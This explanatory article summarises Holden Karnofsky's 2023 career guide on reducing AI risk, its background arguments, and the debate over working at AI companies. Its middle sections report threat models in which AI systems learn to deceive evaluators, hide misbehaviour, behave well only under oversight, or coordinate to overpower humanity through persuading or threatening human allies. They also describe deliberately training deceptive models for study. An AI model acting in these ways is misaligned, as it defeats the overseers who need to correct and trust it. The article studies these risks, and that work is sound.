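# Holden Karnofsky's career guide "Jobs That Can Help with the Most Important Century"

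## The Most Important Century series and its lack of practical advice, 2021 to January 2023

*Jobs that can help with the most important century* is a career guide that Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 10 February 2023. It lists the kinds of work he then thought most useful for reducing the risks of advanced AI, including AI safety research, information security, government and forecasting.

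Karnofsky came to the subject from charity evaluation. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for evidence-backed charities in global health and development, and later Open Philanthropy, which makes riskier grants. He was its co-CEO when the guide came out. In March 2023 he began a leave of absence to explore working directly on AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation whose biggest funder was Open Philanthropy.

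Karnofsky wrote the guide for people who already accepted the argument he had made in a 2021 series of posts on the same blog.

### The argument of 2021

*The "most important century" blog post series* argues that the 21st century could matter more for humanity than any before it, because AI might speed up science. The argument starts from a hypothetical technology that Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, named PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as many working together. It would be a form of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Karnofsky chose the new term partly to avoid debates over "artificial general intelligence",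 since he thought something narrower would be enough for his argument.

Karnofsky described two ways developers might build PASTA. The first was modeled on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself and adjusting its network after each win or loss. In principle, developers could train an AI the same way on a "game" whose moves are reading papers and designing experiments, with human judges scoring how fast science advances. Karnofsky called this version wildly impractical. He thought developers would more likely train separate systems for separate roles, such as writing papers or checking them for errors, and then train "manager" AIs to allocate the work. Eventually these systems would together cover everything that had once required a person, perhaps without anyone having set out to build PASTA.

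The next step in the series' argument concerns economic growth. For most of history, more resources supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. This feedback loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra wealth made people richer instead of more numerous. AI systems that can have ideas and copy themselves would restore it. If a technology fully automates innovation, standard growth models give infinite productivity within the century. This result is better read as a sign that the models break down than as a prediction. Karnofsky himself stressed that growth has physical limits, since the galaxy does not contain enough atoms to sustain even today's growth rate for another 10,000 years.

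Karnofsky's main example of what such an explosion could produce was "digital people", conscious people made of software who could live in any virtual environment, run at different speeds and exist in many copies. Such a civilisation could spread through the galaxy and last a very long time, as a utopia, a dystopia or something in between. If PASTA were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend, the AIs might end up running that civilisation themselves.

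All of this depends on PASTA arriving fairly soon. In the 2023 guide, Karnofsky called its arrival more likely than not this century, with a more than 10% chance within about 15 years. His original forecast gave a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a web page that collects such predictions, dates that forecast to 17 August 2021. The guide restates it faithfully but less precisely. It omits the 2060 midpoint, and because it repeats "within 15 years" a year and a half after the original forecast, someone reading it in February 2023 could take the first date to be 2038.

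The numbers came from work by a team at Open Philanthropy. One of its methods compared the computation used by AI models with that of a human brain. By that measure, no model in 2021 was even 1% as big as a brain, but it looked likely to be affordable by 2100 to train brain-sized models on extremely difficult tasks, and perhaps to match all the computation animal brains have performed over evolution. A survey of AI researchers gave similar dates. Karnofsky conceded that AI forecasting was not an established field and that there was no expert consensus, as there was on climate change. His percentages are best taken as a considered personal judgement, though a reader need only accept that the chance is not tiny for the argument to start.

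### A call to vigilance

Karnofsky (2021) did not close the series by telling people what to do, as a series with this thesis normally would. In *Call to vigilance*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 September, he explained that too many questions were open about which actions would help and which would do harm. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) later described a dilemma for AI developers. Moving too fast could lead to catastrophe, but moving too slowly could let someone less cautious cause one, so even a well-meaning person could not be sure whether to speed up AI development or slow it down.

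So Karnofsky asked readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. They should take whatever robustly good actions they could find and otherwise get into a better position to act later. That might mean learning about AI, science, policy and national security, or moving their careers in a more relevant direction when a chance came up. It might also mean meeting other people with the same concerns, for which he recommended the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. The one thing they could do on the spot was fill in a form about their skills and interests, so that he and his colleagues could find them when, say, a grantee had a job to fill. (In June 2024 he added a note pointing to a newer census run by 80,000 Hours, which he thought employers were more likely to use.)

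The series ended its argument about the fate of the galaxy by offering readers a sign-up form, and Karnofsky recognised that this was modest. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that the question of what to do had been the "lamest part" of the series. He blamed the state of the field, saying that AI systems were not yet capable enough for interesting experiments, so people who went into AI safety mostly theorised, while others raised awareness or built up the community. Both groups needed a high tolerance for not knowing whether their work was achieving anything. Karnofsky was speaking in hindsight and by then worked at the AI company Anthropic, but his account fits what he wrote at the time.

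### Aptitudes before jobs

Karnofsky did give career advice in 2021, but it was not specifically about AI. On 4 June, three months before the series ended, he published *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky, 2021) for people who give great weight to the far future. The usual approach, which he associated with 80,000 Hours, was to pick a cause and then a path to a particular role in it. He suggested starting instead from an "aptitude", a kind of skill that a person can build in many settings, including organisations with no link to the cause, and later apply wherever it turns out to matter.

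He described nine of these:

- building and running organisations
- politics and bureaucracy
- research on big strategic questions
- communication
- entrepreneurship
- community building
- software engineering
- information security
- academia

For each, he tried to explain how people could test themselves and tell whether they were on track. Someone who hoped to become a communicator, for instance, could take almost any journalism job that brought regular feedback from an audience, and should have a fair idea of their promise within two or three years. Someone aiming for influence in government should ask how fast they were rising by the institution's own standards.

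Karnofsky reasoned that whether a job is open in a given cause in a given year is largely luck, so people who aim at one job learn little about themselves if they don't get it. People who work on an aptitude get feedback sooner. He also declined to rank the aptitudes by impact. He thought people within one aptitude probably differed far more in impact than the aptitudes themselves did, so an outstanding performer in any of them would likely do more good than someone barely managing in a role that seemed more important. His rule of thumb was roughly to do what you will succeed at. He was nervous about giving this advice, and closed by discouraging people from making a radically different choice because of it.

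A list of jobs starts instead from a particular danger and its likely sources, and names the positions that could reduce it. Such a list goes out of date as the openings change, and Karnofsky warned in the 2023 guide that he expected a lot to change from year to year. Advice about aptitudes should stay useful for longer. But a reader whom the series had convinced that AI might determine how the century goes would learn from the June post how to become good at something, not what work the problem needed.

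Karnofsky had written that the jobs on his list and 80,000 Hours' list overlapped heavily, although the organisation billed his perspective as very different from its own when he discussed the post on its podcast, in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. He wanted people to consider their decisions from both perspectives and ideally from several others. He also admitted that information security and academia were hardly aptitudes in his sense, since each is more or less a career path already. Information security later became one of the main entries in the guide.

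### The missing premises

To recommend particular jobs, Karnofsky needed a more specific account of what could go wrong. He began it in 2022 with *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where he acknowledged that the original series had "relatively little to say" about what people could do. On *Implications of Most Important Century*, the forum page that collects the new posts, he presented them as an attempt to answer the question "So what? What can I do to help?"

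Karnofsky used "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He argued that numbers alone could be enough, whereas earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that outwits humanity. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, he calculated that whoever trained the first human-level system, in about 2036 in his example, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. He considered the objection that people could switch off the servers, and replied that AIs could persuade or threaten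 human allies into renting property for them, or fake normal work on a company's own machines.

For this calculation, Karnofsky explicitly assumed that AIs were coordinating to overthrow humanity, and considered only whether they would win. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* discusses why they might try. He says an AI has an "aim" if it makes choices and plans that lead to a particular state of the world, as a chess program's moves lead to checkmate, even if it doesn't desire anything.

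The problem comes from training by trial and error. If a person rewards an AI for answers that seem honest and accurate, the person will eventually make a mistake, marking down a true answer and rewarding a false one. Karnofsky's example was himself, defensively rejecting evidence against one of his own blog posts. The AI could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to work out what the person believes and give the answer they will think correct. The second approach scores just as well when the person is right and better when the person is wrong, so training will favour it if it runs long enough. An AI that makes plans as well as answering questions could learn in the same way to mislead people about what it has done. Since power and resources help with almost any aim, a capable enough system with an unintended aim would have reason to take control.

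Karnofsky concluded that disaster is likely by default, but he assumed that developers take no specific countermeasures, so his conclusion is more a case for countermeasures than a forecast. He was also less sure of the mechanism than the post's title suggests. Within weeks he wrote that his argument was not "anywhere near watertight", and that this kind of training might work as intended.

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky argued that developers who took countermeasures might not be able to tell whether they had worked. A crash test gives a fairly good idea of what happens to a car in a real crash, but he gave four reasons why testing AI might be less reliable. The Lance Armstrong problem, named after the cyclist who hid his doping for years, is that an AI that has stopped deceiving people can look the same as one that has become better at it. The King Lear problem is that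 an AI may behave well while people have power over it but differently once it could take power from them, and nobody can safely create that second situation as a test. The lab mice problem is that the AI systems of the time were not advanced enough to show the behaviour researchers most needed to study, such as manipulating people. The first contact problem is that methods that work on human-level AI may fail on AI far beyond human abilities, which nobody has any experience with. As AI improves, the lab mice problem eases but the other three get worse.

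Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on 13 January 2023, tells a story in which competition leads sensible people to build such systems anyway. Customer-service AIs give out false information, so companies train them to stop, and this seems to work. Later, more capable AIs fake research data and steal money. Companies again train against whatever misbehavior they catch, which mostly teaches the AIs not to get caught. When a worried employee proposes holding back, a colleague answers that a less cautious company would just go ahead, and rejects lobbying, tighter security and more safety research for much the same reason. By the time the warning signs are unmistakable, AIs are running too much of the economy for anyone to stop them.

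Karnofsky offered this story as an illustration, not as evidence, and thought its details were very unlikely to match the future. He added that things could also go badly with AI that does exactly what its users want, for instance if an authoritarian government stole a leading model. The story included several points at which someone could have changed the outcome. Alignment research, which tries to make powerful AI systems that have no unintended aims, might have given the worried employee an easy fix to propose. Safety standards that bound every company would have weakened the colleague's excuse.

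The posts then became more practical. Karnofsky (2023) wrote *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* on 25 January for people who had an audience, even a small one. The jobs guide followed on 10 February and *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* on 20 February, according to the podcast directory Chartable's dates for the audio versions. A post on what major governments could do came after that.

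## What the guide of February 2023 recommended and why

*Jobs that can help with the most important century* starts from the idea that people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else. Karnofsky concluded that most people's biggest opportunity to help was through a full-time job or the money they earned from one. He later wrote, in an index of his AI posts on Cold Takes, that the guide probably gave the best overview of what he thought was worth working on.

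Karnofsky offered no evidence for the premise, but it is plausible because people spend years training for their jobs. It is also a reason to be cautious about changing jobs, since someone who is excellent at one thing may be mediocre at another. Much of the guide's general advice deals with this problem.

### Four ways to reduce risk

Karnofsky chose the jobs by asking what could reduce the risks he had described in earlier posts. His four answers were alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects and strong security.

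Karnofsky saw three main hopes for alignment researchers, who would also have to make their systems competitive with the best available. They might learn to read an AI's "digital brain" and see what it is aiming for, instead of inferring this from its behaviour. They might get useful work from an AI while limiting it, for instance by leaving certain information out of its training. Or they might use some AIs to criticise and supervise others. He didn't expect such techniques to work indefinitely, but thought they might work long enough for early, safe systems to take over much of the research. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said there is "a lot to hate" about this plan, since it puts the problem off until everything is moving very fast. He still thought it could succeed, because AIs might do the equivalent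 of thousands of years of human research in a few months.

Standards and monitoring means safety requirements that every potentially dangerous AI project must meet, with checks and enforcement. Karnofsky imagined that leading companies would begin by promising not to release a system unless they could show it was safe. Newer companies would feel pressure to do the same, and governments might eventually write the rules into law and treaties. Most of all, he wanted to change incentives, because a company that has to pass a safety test before it can sell its product has a commercial reason to work on safety. Drug companies, similarly, have become good at clinical trials because the US regulator demands them.

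The weakness of this idea is that cautious companies may follow the standard while others ignore it and move faster. Karnofsky suggested letting a company proceed once it could show that a rival was about to build the same thing. Wiblin objected that the least careful company could then lead all the others to proceed too. Karnofsky answered that even if the standard collapsed after a few years, the leading companies would have had better incentives in the meantime.

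Karnofsky uses "careful AI project" to mean a leading AI developer that puts reducing risk ahead of keeping its lead. Such a company could look for signs of danger in its own systems and warn the world. It could also use its credibility as a leader to lobby governments, or offer rivals a share of its profits in return for some control over what they release. Karnofsky admitted that staying competitive and reducing risk can conflict, because the company has to be aggressive enough to stay near the front while spending much of its effort on things that don't help it stay there.

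Strong security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can run the model without paying to train it. They can also retrain it to remove any safe behaviour its developers built in. A theft could therefore undo the work of alignment researchers and let someone reckless catch up with a careful company.

Karnofsky listed eight kinds of work. The table below matches them to these four aims, judging by the reasons he gave for each.

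| Work | What it mainly serves | What a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and engineering | Alignment research; threat assessment also supports standards | Technical ability, not necessarily in AI |
| Information security | Strong security | Security expertise, or willingness to start in a junior role, probably outside AI |
| Other jobs at AI companies | Careful AI projects | Suits generalists, with major pros and cons |
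| Government and think tanks | Standards and monitoring | Suits generalists, but impact probably takes a long time |
| Politics | All four, indirectly | A clear view of which politicians to help |
| Forecasting | All four, through better decisions | A strong forecasting record; part-time work is possible |
| "Meta" careers | All four, by helping other people into useful jobs | Varies |
| Low-guidance projects | Mostly standards and careful AI projects | An immediate sense of "That's me" |

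Most of the openings were in the US and UK, where the biggest AI companies were based. The "other jobs at AI companies" are those outside safety and security, and Karnofsky called them a debatable choice.

### Safety research and engineering

Alignment researchers and engineers could work at AI companies, in university labs or at nonprofits. Karnofsky said that these jobs take a lot of talent but not necessarily years of experience or a particular degree. He had seen people move from fields such as physics and succeed very quickly, and he expected that more engineers would be needed over time.

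He also warned newcomers that most people in alignment consider a lot of other people's work useless at best. A project labeled "safety research" therefore may not help, and he suggested taking perhaps a day every few months to think about how one's work fits into the larger problem. He was most excited about research that directly tackled the obstacles to measuring safety, such as the Lance Armstrong problem. He told Wiblin and Harris that he was less excited about research that companies would have to do anyway to sell their products.

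Karnofsky thought two areas were even more under-invested than alignment. One was threat assessment, which studies how dangerous AI systems might become rather than how to make them safer. He borrowed the method from medicine, where researchers give mice cancer to study cures. AI researchers could create a similar "model organism" by deliberately training a model to deceive and manipulate people. They could then study what kinds of training lead to deception and whether existing safety techniques can remove it.

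A clear demonstration of a deceptive AI might also persuade people to accept stricter standards. If researchers tried hard and couldn't produce one, that would be some evidence that the threat was low, though Karnofsky thought low risk was inherently harder to show, because a more capable system might still be dangerous. He recognised that making deceptive AIs on purpose is risky, but thought it better to see the behaviour first in a model too weak to succeed than to produce it by accident in a very powerful one.

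By July 2023, Karnofsky thought threat assessment was probably the category most in need of more work. It helps with the lab mice problem, since researchers don't have to wait for deception to appear on its own. It helps much less with the King Lear problem, because researchers can't learn from a weak model what a strong one would do with a real chance to take power.

The other area was anti-misuse research, which tries to make AI systems hard to use for purposes such as building bioweapons or spreading propaganda. It differs from alignment because the danger comes from the user's aims. Karnofsky expected companies to do the easiest work anyway, to make their products fit for sale. He thought the neglected work would come later, when it might be important to prevent even very rare misuse.

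### Information security

Karnofsky thought one more good person could plausibly help as much in security as in alignment. From what he had seen, AI companies had a lot of trouble finding good security staff. AI might also create an unusual security problem, because a powerful model could be valuable enough for a state to make an all-out effort to steal it, and software is much harder to protect than uranium.

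Karnofsky called security a mature field with plenty of mentors, but also a badly neglected way to reduce AI risk. He explained in a footnote that most good security people were working on something other than AI. He expected more of them to move to AI once systems became extraordinarily capable, but thought that might be too late because the hardest defences could take many years to work out.

The objection Karnofsky heard most often was that AI companies could hire the best people from the security industry. He told Wiblin that anyone who had tried this knew it was a nightmare. When Open Philanthropy was looking for a security specialist, he asked one professional to look out for candidates, and the person laughed at him. He also said that a company can't add security at the last minute, because its culture and working practices take years to build.

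Wiblin then asked whether the effort might be hopeless, since a large state could easily pay for the theft of a model even if it cost a billion dollars. Karnofsky replied that when a theft is very hard, the thieves may fail or take months longer, and the careful company could have a better system by then. This answer is convincing if AI is improving quickly and the company uses the extra months well, but much less convincing if the stolen model is already dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

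### Government, politics and forecasting

Karnofsky saw a lot of value in giving governments, especially the US government, good advice about AI. People could also start in another area of technology policy and move to AI later, because he expected governments to pay more attention to AI over time. He particularly wanted more people to study the state of AI in countries that might one day have major AI projects and that outsiders find hard to understand. A government that misjudges a rival's progress could race unnecessarily or fail to see that an agreement on safety standards is possible.

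He admitted that he did not yet have many concrete policies for these advisers to recommend. He published preliminary suggestions for governments on Cold Takes two weeks later, on 24 February. In July he told Wiblin and Harris that he was more pessimistic about legislation in the short run than many people in effective altruism. So at that stage, the case for a government career rested mostly on the chance that it would put someone in a position to help later.

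The guide gave only a short paragraph to jobs in politics, such as running campaigns or analysing polls. The aim was to put "sane and reasonable" people in power, and Karnofsky left readers to decide which politicians those were.

For forecasting, he had in mind organisations such as Metaculus and Good Judgment, which ask people to put probabilities on world events and track their accuracy. Good forecasts of when AI could defeat humanity, or of whether a line of safety research will succeed, would help almost everyone else on the list make decisions. He conceded that such questions seem very hard for these methods. Forecasters learn how accurate they are by answering many questions that resolve soon, and a good record on elections may be weak evidence of how well someone can predict an event with no precedent. People could try the work in their spare time by building up a record on public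 sites.

People in "meta" careers help others learn about the issues, develop skills and find useful jobs. Under the same heading, Karnofsky mentioned jobs that put a person in a good position to donate, spread helpful messages or build skills for later.

### Projects with little guidance

Karnofsky listed a final group of projects after the ordinary jobs because they did not exist yet or had barely begun, so nobody could offer much mentorship. He thought the impact could be huge if one of them worked.

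The biggest task was to develop the safety standards themselves. Someone had to work out which observations would show that an AI system was becoming dangerous, and what a company should then have to prove before continuing. Karnofsky suggested starting with why people believed the systems of the time were not dangerous, and what exactly those systems couldn't do. If this went well, he expected new jobs in refining the standards, auditing companies from outside and persuading companies and governments to adopt them. The work turned out to be hard. By July 2023 he had spent time advising a group that tested AI models, and he told Wiblin that the results depend on how testers prompt a model and which tools they give it. Outside auditors also tend to know less about a model than the company that built it.

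He also wanted independent organisations to provide services that AI companies might not provide for themselves. Alignment research might eventually require access to the most advanced models, which would be extremely expensive and belong to a few companies. A third party could make those companies more willing to give outside researchers access by vetting the researchers, helping them with security and negotiating over intellectual property. Another organisation could collect good practices in areas such as security and governance and share them between companies without revealing confidential information.

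The guide also raised the possibility of training board members. AI companies were already looking for well-qualified people to join their boards, but Karnofsky knew of few who were both prominent enough to be considered and well informed about the risks. An advisory board, unlike a governing board, cannot replace the chief executive, but he thought its advice could still be quite powerful because a company that ignored it might face a backlash from employees and the public.

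The last item was "thinking and stuff", which meant coming up with issues and policies that nobody had considered yet. Karnofsky hesitated to recommend it as a main career because it suits people who need very little guidance.

### Helping without changing jobs

The guide does not include communications among its careers, but it puts spreading messages first among the things people could do whatever their job, through social media or conversations with friends and colleagues. In a post two weeks earlier, Karnofsky had argued that practically everyone could help in this way, but that it could backfire. Someone who tells a friend that AI will be powerful and dangerous may convey only that it will be powerful, because that is easier to understand, and the friend may then help build AI to get there before the wrong people do. By July he expected more jobs in communication to appear as the policies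 worth explaining became clearer.

He also advised people to keep their options open by building up the money, confidence and support they would need to leave a job when a big opportunity came along. This gets harder as a career goes on. He told Wiblin he thought someone who could leave a successful career when necessary had more expected impact than someone already in a "high-impact" job but not excelling at it.

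There were few obvious places to donate in early 2023, although Karnofsky mentioned the Long-Term Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy had supported. He suggested setting money aside to give later, perhaps in investments likely to grow a lot if AI became much more capable. Donors would then have the most money when he expected it to be most useful, because safety research would probably become more expensive along with AI models. He also suggested learning about the risks and trying out the latest AI models. He considered serving on the board of an AI company or another key organisation one of the best ways to help outside a full-time job, though few people would have the chance.

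### Choosing well and working sustainably

Karnofsky thought it was bad to rush into one of these jobs when it was a mediocre fit. He told Wiblin to imagine an accountant who is thriving, making connections and ready to move into AI when a chance comes up, and a similar person who has forced themselves into alignment research and is barely keeping their job. He expected the accountant to have more impact. This follows from his premise about jobs, but only if the accountant does move into AI, and he admitted that the move could be hard.

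He advised people to form their own views on the main risks, or to work for an organisation whose leaders they trusted. Few of the jobs come with instructions to follow, and whatever people do, someone will almost certainly think it useless or harmful. People who worry mainly about who builds powerful AI first often favour moving fast, which looks reckless to those who fear that haste could be disastrous for everyone. Some critics think humanity is more or less doomed without a radical breakthrough in alignment, so they see most of the jobs on the list as a waste of time, and some as harmful because they speed AI up. Others dismiss the risks and object to anything that slows AI down. Karnofsky said this criticism can be very demoralising, but is easier to bear for people who have thought their choices through.

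His final advice was to "jog, don't sprint". Sceptics sometimes ask why anyone who really believes this is the most important century would work normal hours, have hobbies or raise children if an extra hour of work might affect the fate of humanity.

Karnofsky replied that how much good people do depends mainly on which job they choose, how good they are at it and how good their judgement is, rather than on how many hours they work. He thought that going "all in" threatens their mental health and makes them less open-minded, so they may work harder at the wrong thing. He had already criticised heroic efforts in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, an essay on hard, open-ended research. He wrote there that when Superman finds that his enemy has kryptonite, the best thing he can do is fly away and be useful somewhere else.

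The reply is strongest for work whose direction is uncertain, such as deciding which research to pursue, and weaker for work with a clear goal. A security team that knows which weaknesses to fix will probably fix more of them in a longer week, at least until its members get tired. Karnofsky said he was speaking from observation, and he gave no figures. Other writers in the same community have seen similar things. *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists mistakes people make when they feel heroic responsibility, such as cutting corners that turn out to matter. *My Model Of EA Burnout* suggests instead that people burn out because they spend too long serving the values they think they should have and neglect the ones they actually have. If so, shorter hours alone won't protect someone who took a job out of duty, though Karnofsky's advice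 to find a good fit might.

Another forum post, *A simple argument for trying less hard*, takes the uncertainty further by pointing out that safety work can speed up AI and that it contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But people who can't tell whether their work helps or harms have as much reason to stop as to work moderately. Karnofsky's advice makes sense only if careful people can do more good than harm on average, and he evidently thought they could.

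### A security engineer in 2023

A security engineer who has spent five years protecting a bank's systems, and enjoys the work, might be convinced by Karnofsky's argument about AI and think first of retraining as an alignment researcher. The guide allows for this, since people from other technical fields have done it, but the switch would mean giving up a skill that AI companies badly need for one the engineer may not be good at. For much the same reason, *We need non cybersecurity people too*, a forum post by a mentor to people in security and IT, recommends that they consider staying in their field.

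A security job at an AI company looks better in nearly every way. The engineer already has the expertise, and the work directly serves one of the four aims. Two of Karnofsky's colleagues, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), had reported that Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and still hadn't found one. Candidates told them it was a seller's market, with top people earning six or seven figures. In April 2023, two months after the guide, 80,000 Hours added security to its priority career paths (*Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, 2023). It advised people against entering the field if they wouldn't be happy doing the work, but our engineer is already happy doing it.

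The engineer would still have things to learn. Bloomfield, who reviewed security careers for 80,000 Hours, described asking the security chief of a large technology company how AI start-ups should protect themselves. The chief's suggestions included cyber insurance, which would cover a company's losses but do nothing for the rest of the world if someone misused a stolen model. Bloomfield added that many security professionals don't even try to defend against attacks by states. An engineer from a bank might have the same habits, so Karnofsky's advice to study the risks and form one's own views would be useful. For an engineer who needed more experience first, Zabel and Muehlhauser's best guess was to train with a top team at a company such as Google, or perhaps in government.

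Bloomfield warned that some organisations have security teams mainly to satisfy regulators, and that people in these teams often find they achieve very little. An engineer choosing an employer should therefore ask how much say the security team has, and also whether the company's leaders seem trustworthy.

The number of jobs is the main uncertainty. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that work on global catastrophic risks, mostly in AI, had room for about 3 to 15 security experts. They thought it more likely than not that the number would exceed 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would exceed 75. One more good person could make a real difference in such a small field, but a few dozen jobs aren't enough for everyone who reads a career guide. If no suitable job were open, Karnofsky would advise staying at the bank, continuing to get better at the work, saving some money and being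 ready to leave.

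## How readers received the guide, and the dispute over working at AI companies

The guide drew little public discussion. On the Effective Altruism Forum, it received three comments and a score of 57, based on readers' votes. On LessWrong, another forum where many AI safety researchers post, it had a score of 24 and no comments by the summer of 2024.

Readers of these forums did care about the subject. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Career choice* topic page lists Karnofsky's 2021 post on aptitudes with 450 points and 37 comments, and Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice*, posted in May 2023, with 213 points and 20 comments.

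Forum scores are only a rough measure of influence, because both copies of the guide were reposts and the scores don't count people who read it on Cold Takes or listened to the audio version. But there is little other sign that it circulated widely. The article at the top of *Career choice*, last edited two months after the guide came out, describes Karnofsky's aptitudes but doesn't mention the guide. One of the few exchanges in the comments was about a side remark. A reader asked why Karnofsky would no longer write an old list of research questions in quite the same way, and he replied that he had only skimmed the list and might reframe some of the questions.

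The guide's most debatable advice was about AI company jobs outside safety and security. People in effective altruism argued about such jobs for years afterwards, mostly without mentioning the guide.

### Company X

AI companies hire for many roles that need no technical skills, and Karnofsky gave three reasons why someone might take one. The company might use powerful AI more carefully than its rivals would, which could make helping it worthwhile even if that sped up AI somewhat. A valued employee could also speak up about the company's decisions and affect its leaders' incentives, though Karnofsky generally advised against taking a job mainly for this. Finally, employees would learn about AI, which might help them move to more useful work later.

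The objection is that these employees help the company build dangerous AI before anyone has paid much attention to the risks or prepared for them. In the post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called this "a pretty reasonable take". He left the question open, saying it obviously depended on how the reader felt about Company X compared with others.

The argument about learning is the weakest of the three, since it would apply equally to a reckless company. A senior researcher is more likely to have influence than a new recruiter. So most of the case depends on the company being unusually careful, which is hard for an applicant to judge from outside.

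### Grace's case for slowing down

Karnofsky credited the objection to Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published seven weeks before the guide, Grace had criticised people worried about extinction for dismissing the idea of slowing AI down. She thought they were willing to attempt the enormous task of making superhuman AI safe but gave up on slowing AI down at the first difficulty.

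A common reason for giving up is that someone less careful would build AI first. Grace tested this argument with simple games. In an ordinary arms race, each of two players can spend one unit to build weapons, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Building is always the better choice. But if building AI is certain to destroy everything, neither player has a reason to build it, whatever the other does.

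She then assumed a 50% chance that everyone loses everything if anyone builds. The table gives your average result in that game.

| | Your rival builds | Your rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

If you build alone, you are equally likely to win ten units or lose ten, and building uses up one unit either way. If only your rival builds, you lose your ten units whether or not the world survives. Your best choice is therefore to do whatever your rival does, and two players who trust each other can both hold back.

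With Grace's other numbers unchanged, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never better if it is above 90%. Grace says she made up the numbers, and they can't establish which game the AI companies are really playing. But her example shows that "someone else will build it" isn't enough to justify racing.

Grace also doubted that rivals need a treaty to hold back. She noted that practically nobody eats sand, because practically everyone can see that it's a bad idea, and that countries have held back from valuable technologies such as human cloning without much explicit agreement. She thought they could hold back from AI too if enough people understood the danger, or if working on it became disreputable.

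She was less definite about jobs. Under the heading "Safety from speed, clout from complicity", she accepted that work on AI capabilities might prepare a researcher for safety work, or put a careful person in "the room where AI happens". She was particularly sceptical of the second argument. She reasoned that if superhuman AI will pursue bad aims whoever builds it, good intentions matter very little unless they stop people from switching it on. But she added that the world is messier than her models and that she would still value being in the room highly.

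Grace's scepticism is therefore strongest if alignment is very hard. If it is moderately hard, a careful company might solve it where a careless one wouldn't try, so it would matter who is in charge.

### Karnofsky's interests

Karnofsky had a personal stake in the question, which he disclosed in the guide's footnotes. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was president and co-founder of Anthropic. She had previously worked at OpenAI and owned shares in both companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant. It had also funded many of the other organisations he pointed readers to, including Metaculus, three training programmes for newcomers to AI safety, and two nonprofits on whose boards he sat, Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research.

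These interests don't make his argument wrong, and readers can check the reasoning about Company X for themselves. The interests matter more where readers have to rely on his judgement, especially about whether a particular company is careful, because his household stood to gain if talented people thought well of Anthropic. The guide named Anthropic alongside DeepMind and OpenAI as a place with an alignment team, rather than singling it out. His concession to critics went against his family's financial interest, which makes it a little more credible.

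The grants are a milder problem. Open Philanthropy doesn't profit when someone joins an organisation it funds, but it had already judged these organisations worth funding, so its co-CEO's recommendation of them was not an independent opinion.

### The quarrel over safety jobs

In July 2023, Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that one of his main hopes was still for a careful company near the front of AI development. He was then on leave to help the Alignment Research Center and others work out safety standards that major AI companies were likely to sign, as he had explained in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*.

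Some critics went further than the objection Karnofsky had conceded. In February 2024 Remmelt, a frequent critic of AI companies, argued on LessWrong that even technical safety research at these companies is net harmful. By that summer, the post had about as many points as the guide, but it had 24 comments and the guide had none.

The claim could plausibly be true. Customers won't buy a model that insults them or makes things up, so research that stops this also makes the model easier to sell. Karnofsky had expected companies to do the easiest work against misuse for commercial reasons. A well-known safety team may also improve a company's reputation and attract staff who would otherwise stay away.

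This is a good reason to ask what a particular safety team does, but a weaker reason to avoid all of them, because some safety research has little commercial value and other companies can use the published results. For instance, a study of how models learn to deceive people could help everyone who trains models.

Critics also objected to the 80,000 Hours job board, which the guide had recommended as a place to start looking. The board described Anthropic as working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems" and noted that OpenAI had roles in alignment and safety. One critic replied that newcomers couldn't be expected to know about the race between the companies or the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, and that 80,000 Hours should warn them. This complaint is persuasive even if the jobs are worth taking, because the guide's advice depends on comparing companies, and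 applicants can't do that from a description that leaves out the main criticisms.

### Is the race a coordination problem?

About a year after his leave began, Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy to continue the same work at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Open Philanthropy, *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). In 2025 he joined Anthropic, which his wife helped to run. As an employee, he now had a direct interest in the dispute.

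Karnofsky defended Anthropic's place in the AI race in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that the race isn't a coordination problem, because most of Anthropic's rivals would not slow down even if Anthropic did. Many people think it is one, in which every company would like to slow down but none will do it alone. If they were right, each company that joined would make it harder for the others to slow down, and a serious offer to stop might let them all stop.

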